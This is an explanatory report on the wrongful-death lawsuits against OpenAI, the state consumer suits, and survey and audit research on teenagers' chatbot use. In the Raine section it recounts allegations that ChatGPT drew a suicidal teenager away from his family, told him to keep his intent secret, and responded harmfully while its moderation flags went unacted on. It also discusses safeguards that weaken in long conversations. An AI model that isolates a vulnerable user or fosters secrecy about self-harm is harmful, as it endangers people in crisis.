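The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam had shown, while it had seen everything and was still there. In March 2025 he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT allegedly told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, and it urged him to keep this within their conversation. It then offered to help him think about whom he might tell, or to keep it between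 the two of them.

ChatGPT's only information about Raine's mother came from his messages, so it had little basis for advising him not to confide in her. If the complaint quotes the exchange fairly, the advice also did not meet OpenAI's standard. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help.

### The rules for talking about suicide

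The Raines argue that these conversations resulted from OpenAI's design choices. According to the complaint, OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with instructions to give users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage self-harm. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

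OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive, empathic language. There is a reasonable case for continuing to talk, since a flat refusal could leave someone in crisis with nobody to turn to. But a model that must keep discussing self-harm may end up reinforcing what the person says about it.

According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April because of the February change. The timing fits that explanation, but his mental health was also getting worse, which could have increased his use under either set of rules.

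Adam died almost two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update that it withdrew in April 2025, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. The lawsuit alleges that earlier versions of GPT-4o were already too sycophantic, and that OpenAI made users dependent on them through human-like mannerisms and a memory that stored intimate details.

### What OpenAI's monitoring flagged

OpenAI runs moderation software that scores messages and images for signs of self-harm, violence and sexual content. According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called it his "primary lifeline". By March he was using it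 for nearly four hours a day.

The Raines argue that OpenAI had the information it needed to recognise a crisis, but neither ended the conversations nor started an emergency procedure. In August 2025 OpenAI explained that human reviewers examined conversations in which users planned to harm others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. At the time, it had also not yet introduced parental controls.

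A company with hundreds of millions of users can't call someone's family every time its software flags a message. The complaint cites OpenAI's claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had sent one message a week, a 0.2% error rate would have produced a million wrong classifications every week.

This is a good reason not to act on a single flag, but a much weaker one for not acting on 23 high-confidence flags from one account, especially when OpenAI's own system had recorded that the user was 16. The flags were useful mainly as a pattern, so it matters a great deal whether anything at OpenAI looked for patterns across weeks of conversation.

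The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This figure is less informative because it probably includes appropriate replies as well as harmful ones. A reply that tells someone to call the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, for example, also mentions suicide.

### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in a filing on 25 November 2025. Gizmodo noted that Bloomberg and NBC News described the filing without linking to it. Public knowledge of the filing therefore came largely from those two outlets' reports.

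OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to a Bloomberg report published by Insurance Journal (2025). The filing says Adam told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts, among other significant risk factors, for several years before he first used it. He also said that in the weeks and days before his death he had repeatedly asked people for help, including people he trusted, and that they had ignored him. OpenAI counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people.

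Adam Raine's family and OpenAI seem to agree that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, since the family's complaint includes a statement from Adam saying so, but they disagree about what this implies. His history makes it more plausible that he would have been in danger without the chatbot. It also means that a harmful reply could have hurt him more than it would have hurt someone who was well. No one can tell from the chats what he would have done if ChatGPT had responded differently, or if he had never used it.

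Raine's reports that people ignored him are important evidence of how he felt, but they give only his side. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to see his family this way, so a court may have to consider how much the conversations shaped the account OpenAI now relies on.

Counts of the helpful replies vary. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* describes a Washington Post analysis of Adam's account data that found 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI's count may be compatible with this, because it also included suggestions that he talk to people he trusted. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes referred him to help, but they object to its other replies. A hundred good replies don't make up for a few that helped him plan his death, though a complaint that quotes the worst replies doesn't show how typical they were.

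OpenAI also argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of the NBC News report. The company's terms of use require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its protections. OpenAI said that Adam had tried to bypass these protections. It also blamed his failure to heed warnings and others' failure to respond to "obvious signs of distress".

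The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's description of the misuse as possibly "unforeseeable" is hard to accept, because the company had trained its models to respond to people who express suicidal intent. It could still argue that it expected such use but could not prevent every harmful reply. The parental consent rule also raises a question about OpenAI's own conduct, if its system had recorded Adam's age and let him keep using ChatGPT.

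The filing cites another part of the terms of use, in which users agree that they use ChatGPT at their own risk and "will not rely on output as a sole source of truth". This makes users responsible for avoiding overreliance, but it is unlikely to prevent it, since even on-screen disclaimers often have little effect. The clause also addresses factual errors, whereas Adam had allegedly come to rely on ChatGPT for companionship and for advice about his family, where there was often no fact to check.

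OpenAI also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, but Edelson says the company rushed the model to market without full testing. OpenAI further argued that the family's claims are barred by Section 230, a law that largely shields online platforms from liability for content on their services.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had used selected parts of the chats that "require more context". It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public can't read them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision. The full transcripts could settle several disputes, including what ChatGPT wrote after each time it referred Raine to help.

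### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reports that OpenAI published an account of ChatGPT's safeguards on the day the Raines sued. The company acknowledged that the safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions", where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI added that its filters sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was. In the post, OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" but did not say that the safeguards had failed in Adam's case.

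OpenAI did not explain why the training degrades, but the way language models work suggests some reasons. A model produces each reply by predicting what should come next in the text it is given, which includes the company's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The instructions make up much of this text at first, but after hundreds of messages nearly all of it is the conversation. If the conversation has been intimate and agreeable, the model is more likely to continue in the same way. A single bad reply can make the problem worse, because it stays in the text and becomes part of the pattern the model continues.

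If developers train a model to handle talk of suicide mostly with short examples, the behaviour may not carry over to a conversation that has lasted for weeks. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, or the user starts a new one, the model may lose earlier warning signs unless a separate memory feature has saved them. A filter that scores messages one at a time may miss a danger that is clear only from many messages together.

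Long use would lead to more failures even if the safeguards did not weaken, because each risky exchange is another chance for them to fail. If the probability of a harmful reply is *p* in each risky exchange and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply in *n* such exchanges is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of a harmful reply in each risky exchange | At least one in 20 exchanges | At least one in 100 | At least one in 300 |
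|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | More than 99% |

These invented rates show how a safeguard that performs very well when tested on single replies can still fail someone who talks about suicide every day. In practice, failures are probably not independent, because one bad reply makes the next more likely. Fewer conversations would therefore contain a failure than the table suggests, but those that did could contain several.

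OpenAI has since worked on this weakness. The Decoder reports that in the company's tests of an updated GPT-5, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% for suicide-related messages and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency. OpenAI also said that the model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. If the remaining 5% were a failure rate for each reply, the last row of the table would still apply to someone having such a conversation. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes in May to help the model notice risk that emerges gradually.

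### One proceeding for a dozen lawsuits

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three came from people who alleged that ChatGPT had caused their delusions or other psychological harm. The plaintiffs asked a California court to coordinate these cases with the Raines', since all eight concerned GPT-4o and included many of the same allegations about its design.

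Judge Stephen Murphy agreed, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* of 3 February 2026 lists 12 cases, officially titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). They came from courts in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

Reports differ on the number of cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), published the day before the written order, counts 13. The extra case is probably one that the plaintiffs' lawyers had listed for the judge, who left it out because he had no information that they had given proper notice of it. Mealey's' *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026), published in March, refers to an initial batch of ten. According to Daily Journal, the proceeding also includes a case over the killing of Suzanne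 Adams.

Coordination lets one judge manage pretrial preparation for all the cases, but they remain separate lawsuits and can have separate trials. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing their original eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 people at OpenAI, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Coordination means witnesses need not answer the same questions in each case, and it makes conflicting rulings less likely.

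OpenAI supported coordinating the lawsuits and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case, including the Raines', until the court assigned a trial judge. The Raines had filed their case more than two months before the November lawsuits. On 27 February OpenAI said that the court would assign a judge within days and that plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file new cases. It asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

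The order did not address whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) sets out the legal questions that the cases share, including whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, and the strictest form of product liability would not apply to a service. California courts have taken different approaches to social media. In 2023 a state court dismissed a negligent design claim because it considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court examined each disputed feature separately. Judge Conway's ruling on Character.AI was closer to the federal approach.

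If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs must still identify a defect in its design, which may be difficult, according to National Law Review. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the line that causes a particular behaviour, and an expert can suggest a safer one, but nobody wrote a rule that made ChatGPT produce a particular sentence. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a generative AI system chooses certain words.

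The plaintiffs have a partial answer, because OpenAI chose much of what they object to. It gave ChatGPT a memory, wrote the instructions for conversations about suicide and decided what would happen when its filters flagged a message. The plaintiffs can easily describe a safer alternative to any of these choices, such as ending a conversation after repeated high-confidence flags. They would then need evidence that the alternative would have worked, and OpenAI could reply that cutting off someone in crisis might be more dangerous.

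The lawsuits share another uncertainty, which is how Section 230 applies to chatbots. The law protects online services from claims over content that other people provide, such as a post on a social network. ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, although it learned from other people's writing and responds to what users type. The companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, which Judge Conway was not prepared to accept at an early stage of the Character.AI case.

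A decision on these questions could affect every case in the proceeding. Causation will be harder to decide for all the cases at once, because it depends on each person's health, relationships and conversations.

### Amaurie Lacey and Mathias Habib

Cedric Lacey, whose son Amaurie died by suicide at 17, brought one of the November 2025 lawsuits. Like the Raines, he accuses OpenAI of selling a defective product, failing to warn of its dangers and acting negligently. He also alleges that OpenAI violated a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. In a civil case, breaking a law meant to protect people can help show negligence.

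The petition to coordinate the cases attributes Amaurie's death to harms such as "AI-related delusional disorder" and suicidal thoughts. It uses the same description for all five deaths in the original group, including Adam's, although the complaint about Adam mostly describes despair and dependence rather than delusions. The description therefore reveals little about how Amaurie used ChatGPT or what it wrote to him. Amaurie's family makes similar allegations to Adam's about the same model, but these are not yet evidence that the two boys' conversations were alike.

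The lawsuit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, filed on 14 October 2026, alleges a different route to harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers helped bring the case, describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems, who was at the top of his class and loved hiking, music and film-making. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

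| | Adam Raine | Amaurie Lacey | Mathias Habib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Lawsuit filed | August 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| Mental health before using ChatGPT | Suicidal thoughts for years | Not described in the petition | No earlier problems, according to the lawyers |
| Alleged use of ChatGPT | Schoolwork, then emotional support, for up to four hours a day | Not described in the petition | Philosophical conversations over three months |

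If the allegation about Mathias's health is correct, OpenAI can't make the same argument about earlier risk factors that it made about Adam. But a teenager can hide distress from family and friends, so the lack of a known history doesn't prove that he was well. The transcripts should show whether ChatGPT introduced the philosophical themes or developed ones he had raised. This matters because introducing a dark idea is a different fault from agreeing too readily with a user who already holds it.

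The weakening of safeguards in long conversations may explain less in Mathias's case than in Adam's. Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, describes "a few conversations" over three months, whereas Adam was allegedly having more than 300 chats a day by the end. Someone could discuss whether life is suffering without using the words that a self-harm filter detects, so the filter might never have reacted, even in a short conversation. Blocking the subject would be a poor remedy, since the same questions come up in philosophy and religion classes. A teacher can notice when a student begins to take the argument personally, but ChatGPT has only the student's messages.

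Mathias could not have looked up the view that life is suffering and found it to be false, and the same is true of most of what Sewell's characters wrote. If the complaint is right, he adopted a conclusion about his own life from a fluent and patient chatbot, and nobody who knew him was there to disagree. His case resembles cognitive surrender more closely than Adam's does, though Mathias argued with the chatbot for three months and may have been reasoning hard throughout.

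### Florida and eight more states

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits that raise many of the same concerns. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same outside lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. Their similar allegations are therefore not eight independent findings.

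The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples of harm include encouraging violence, suicide and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. They argue that OpenAI made its products look safe with measures that meant little, such as labelling its app suitable for ages 12 or 13 and over. They also say the company broke a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

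Like Kentucky in its case against Character.AI, the states can focus on what OpenAI said and knew rather than on what caused any one death. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, and this admission could become important evidence. The states' case would be stronger if OpenAI kept making broad promises of safety after learning this instead of promptly disclosing the problem.

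The states also allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did not take appropriate steps to find out which users were children. Montana and others base these claims partly on state privacy laws. A mother and her two children made similar complaints in a proposed class action filed in federal court on 13 October. The issue overlaps with the Raines' case, where OpenAI relies on its rule that minors need a parent's permission. Such a rule protects few children if the company doesn't check who is using the product.

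In their lawsuits, the states argue that OpenAI's models flattered users and imitated human emotion because the company wanted to keep people engaged and make them dependent. OpenAI had already written in August 2025 that it did not aim to hold people's attention and cared more about being "genuinely helpful" than about time spent or clicks. It also said that the flattery in the withdrawn update was an unintended result of training. The states will need internal documents or testimony to show that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent, or knew about the dependence and accepted it.

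The lawsuits also treat ordinary overreliance as a consumer protection problem. The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they complain of poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and AI agents that act against users' wishes, as well as physical harm. OpenAI's defence against the Raines makes this claim more awkward for the company, because it relies on terms of use that tell people not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of truth. The terms don't strictly contradict the alleged marketing, since a reliable source can still make mistakes, but a user who has seen the advertising and never read the terms will probably check ChatGPT's answers less than OpenAI's lawyers say they should.

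## How many young people are at risk, and whether chatbots cause the harm

The lawsuits describe a few teenagers in detail, but they don't show how many others are in danger. That depends on how many young people use chatbots and for what, how often their conversations turn to a crisis, and whether chatbots make harm more likely. Surveys measure use fairly well. The best-known estimate of crisis conversations comes from OpenAI, and few studies have tested whether chatbots harm teenagers.

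### What teenagers use chatbots for

Most American teenagers use chatbots, mainly for information and schoolwork. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center. They found that 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. In the survey, 57% had used chatbots to search for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork. Only 16% had used them for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

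Other surveys suggest that personal use is more common. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families and campaigns for stricter rules, surveyed 1,204 children for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The organisation's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion.

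Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND led two surveys that asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought mental health advice from AI. The share who had was 13.1% in the earlier survey (HealthDay, *13 percent of US teens, young adults use generative AI*, 2025) and 19.2% in the later one (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026).

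| Survey | Respondents | Date | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17 | March 2026 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% (37% of AI users) |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 aged 13–17 | April–May 2025 | Used an AI companion | 72% |
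| HealthDay | 1,058 aged 12–21 | February–March 2025 | Sought mental health advice from generative AI | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Sought mental health advice from a chatbot | 19.2% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Asking a chatbot how to handle an argument with a friend counts as discussing a personal problem, but a teenager might not call it emotional support. The 2026 results come to about 35% of those aged 13 to 15 and 44% of those aged 16 and 17, around three times Pew's 12%. The 2026 survey also asked about AI of every kind and took place five months after Pew's.

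The 72% figure is easy to misread because it relies on a broad definition of "companion." The definition given to participants in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) included ChatGPT and Claude if they used them as companions, for instance to chat about their interests. Only about a third of the teenagers had used a companion for social interaction or relationships. About a third of the sample came from a panel that researchers had not recruited at random, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

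RAND's totals combine teenagers with young adults, who are much more likely to seek mental health advice from chatbots. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (McBain, 2025), 6% of respondents aged 12 to 14 had sought such advice (27 of 433), compared with 11% of those aged 15 to 17 (53 of 475) and 22% of those aged 18 to 21 (32 of 147). The rise in the total from 13.1% to 19.2% in about nine months is probably too large to be chance, although the earlier survey asked about generative AI and the later one about chatbots.

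Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Even with an average this low, a minority could be using it very heavily. For every million teenage users, 2% is 20,000 people, and Adam Raine allegedly spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. The figures also presumably leave out teenagers whom OpenAI has not identified as minors.

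### How far teenagers trust the answers

Half of the teenagers in the companion survey said they didn't trust the information or advice that companions gave, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Dataconomy's *72 percent of US teens are now using AI companions* (2025) reports that trust was somewhat higher at ages 13 and 14 (27%) than at 15 to 17 (20%).

In the 2026 survey, 23% of children said that, if they could choose, they would ask a chatbot before any person for help with schoolwork. 12% would do so about their health or body, as would 27% of daily AI users. Only 5% would turn to a chatbot first to discuss their feelings.

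McBain and colleagues found that 91.7% of young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot considered the advice somewhat or very helpful. That is some evidence of benefit, since they may have felt better or found a useful idea. But in the experiments on flattery, people rated replies more highly when the chatbot took their side, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the advice was good or only pleasant to hear.

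Many children also misunderstand what AI can do. In the 2026 survey, 42% believed that AI can tell true statements from false ones, and only 35% said it cannot. Children who claimed to know a lot about AI did hardly better, with 37% saying it cannot. The question is crude, since a child might agree because chatbots usually get facts right. Still, someone who thinks a chatbot can detect its own errors has little reason to check its answers. Only 51% of the children had heard from their school how to judge whether AI information is accurate.

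Schoolwork offers more opportunities for this kind of overreliance than emotional support does. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and nearly two thirds of those users do so in ways that offload critical thinking. Pew found that one in ten teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

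### How often conversations turn to a crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. (Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or contact a local crisis line elsewhere.)

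OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users belong to more than one group. The estimates aren't broken down by age, so they don't show how many of these users were teenagers.

The number has probably grown. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. The same share of those users would be over 1.5 million people, but the share may have changed because OpenAI has since changed its models and gained new users. The company also warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

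To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the warning signs, had outside mental health experts review them, and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to find most of the relevant conversations will also flag some that aren't relevant. Because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimate. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are in danger. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 people correctly and 999 people wrongly. The estimated rate would then be 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, although OpenAI could correct for this if it knew how often its system was wrong. The estimate could also be too low, since some people hide their intentions.

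OpenAI's estimate shows how often ChatGPT has a chance to help or harm someone in serious distress. Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had put these people in danger. Crisis lines receive many calls about suicide because people in crisis call them for help, and people may turn to ChatGPT for the same reason.

### How many deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

Most teenagers use chatbots, so some of them would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. A rough calculation shows how many. The population behind the RAND survey was 42.8 million Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 21.4 million aged 13 to 17 if the ages are evenly spread. Pew found that 64% of that age group used chatbots. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, recorded a suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 among people aged 14 to 18 in 2021. The expected number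 of deaths among teenage chatbot users in a year is therefore:

21.4 million × 0.64 × 9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 1,230

This is probably a little too high, because the rate rises with age and the official figure covers a slightly older group. A rate of 7 per 100,000 would give about 960.

With roughly a thousand deaths a year, many families would find chatbot conversations on their child's phone, some of them about suicide. A few dozen or a few hundred lawsuits could therefore arise even if chatbots had no effect. The number of lawsuits also depends on publicity, how many lawyers take such cases, and whether parents can open their child's account.

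The calculation doesn't show that chatbots cause deaths, but it doesn't rule that out either, because a serious effect could easily go unnoticed. If chatbots raised the risk among teenage users by 5%, they would cause about 60 extra deaths a year. Chance alone would make a yearly total of 1,230 vary by about 35 in either direction (the square root of 1,230), and changes in other causes of suicide could move it much further. Chatbots may also prevent some deaths, which would not show up in lawsuits.

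Comparing teenagers who confide in chatbots with those who don't would not solve the problem, because the two groups already differ. In the 2026 survey, 16% of the less happy children would turn to a chatbot first to discuss their feelings, compared with 2% of the happiest. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of also seeking a chatbot's advice. Pew's 12% corresponds to about 2.6 million teenagers who have used chatbots for emotional support. At the ordinary rate, about 230 of them would die by suicide each year. If they were already at twice the ordinary risk before using a chatbot, about 460 would die, and the comparison would make chatbots appear to cause suicides even if they had no effect.

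Transcripts can still be evidence in a single case. A base rate predicts roughly how many people will die, but it doesn't explain why a particular person did. Thousands of people would die on the roads even if every car had good brakes, but a mechanic can still find that the brakes failed in one crash. Similarly, a transcript may show that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous information or discouraged them from telling a parent, and it may show what the teenager wrote next.

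If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, they would be responsible for about one in 21 deaths among users (0.05 ÷ 1.05). That would be a reasonable starting estimate for a case with no other evidence. A transcript containing only chemistry homework would lower the estimate almost to zero, and months of conversations that isolated a teenager from their family would raise it considerably. But a transcript doesn't record the rest of someone's life, which is why the Raines and OpenAI can read the same conversations and disagree about what caused Adam's death.

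### Trials and studies over time

In the 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, while children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5. Common Sense Media cautions that a single survey can't show whether AI makes children lonely, lonely children turn to AI, or something else explains both.

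Researchers can partly separate these explanations by surveying the same people more than once. Chinese psychologists led by Shunsen Huang surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and published the results in 2024. The share who seemed dependent on AI rose from 17% in the first survey to 24% in the second. Adolescents with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were more likely to become dependent later, but dependence did not predict worse symptoms. On average, distress seems to have led to dependence rather than the other way round. But an average can hide serious harm to a few people, and the psychologists asked about AI technology in general rather than companion chatbots.

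Randomized trials give stronger evidence about causes. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a way of using the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it and answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

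The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence, which fits poorly with the idea that intimate conversation makes people dependent. In every group, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end.

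That last result has drawn the most attention, but it is the weakest as evidence of cause. The researchers assigned people a type of chatbot and conversation but not an amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Because all the participants were adults, the results may not apply to a 14-year-old who talks to the same character for months.

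Some chatbots help people. In another 2025 trial, researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built to provide therapy, with 210 adults who had or were at risk of mental health problems. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average after four weeks, a significantly larger improvement than in a group that had to wait for access. But Therabot had been trained on examples of good therapy, and staff monitored its conversations and could step in, so the result is weak evidence of how a general chatbot affects a teenager who uses it alone.

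The evidence that ordinary chatbots benefit teenagers comes mostly from surveys. Some teenagers told Common Sense Media that they had used social skills in real life after practising them with an AI companion. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. The figure was 48% among those who were often or sometimes lonely. Not every child who discusses a problem needs a referral, so it's hard to know what the right share would be.

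OpenAI says that nearly half of teenagers stopped using ChatGPT within five minutes of it suggesting a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Many would have stopped soon anyway, so OpenAI would have to compare teenagers who saw the reminder with similar teenagers who didn't to measure its effect.

### Audits by researchers posing as teenagers

In an audit, researchers write the messages themselves, so the results don't depend on who chooses to use a chatbot. Audits show what a chatbot might tell a distressed teenager, but not what the teenager would then do.

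For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where it could. The chatbots had improved at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but often missed less obvious signs of trouble. Common Sense Media reported failures involving anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis, and rated all four an unacceptable risk for mental health support.

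Its 2026 audit tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers on 18 August. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts on many subjects, including 390 different prompts about mental health. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these 390 called for a referral to crisis support. After the launch, ChatGPT gave no referral in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted one. It also fell below the auditors' 95% standard on three of the five most severe kinds of harm, although it refused explicit sexual role play.

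The audit also tested a feature that is supposed to alert parents when a teenager seems to be in danger. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Accounts that the auditors had used for weeks produced four alerts, one of which came three days after the first serious message.

OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its protections work, because alerts take several hours to start working after a parent and teenager link their accounts. According to 凤凰网, a spokesperson said that most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts became active. Common Sense Media said that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. If so, the delay can't explain all the failures, though it may explain many.

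The audit is good evidence that ChatGPT still made many mistakes in September 2026. It is weaker evidence about whether the teenage version made things better or worse, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests. The auditors did not measure how closely the people scoring the replies agreed. They also campaign for restrictions on AI companions for minors, so it would be useful for a group without that position to repeat the audit.

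OpenAI's own tests gave more favourable results, at least for the models available a year earlier. Clinicians compared replies to 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on what counted as a desirable reply. The two sets of results are compatible, since a model can be much better than its predecessor and still miss a quarter of the referrals that psychiatrists consider necessary.

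A missed referral isn't always harmful. Auditors using prepared prompts can only partly reproduce the months of conversation described in the lawsuits.

### Whether adolescents are more vulnerable

Chatbots probably affect adolescents more than adults. The brain systems that respond to emotion and reward mature earlier than those that support planning and self-control, so teenagers may find it harder to end an absorbing conversation. They also tend to care a lot about being accepted, which could make a chatbot's constant approval more attractive. Many mental illnesses first appear in these years, before young people have learned to recognise them or know where to find help.

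Teenagers may also be less likely to tell anyone when something goes wrong, which leaves adults unable to correct bad advice they never hear about. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. In the 2026 survey of children, 17% of chatbot users had seen something from a chatbot they felt was inappropriate, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

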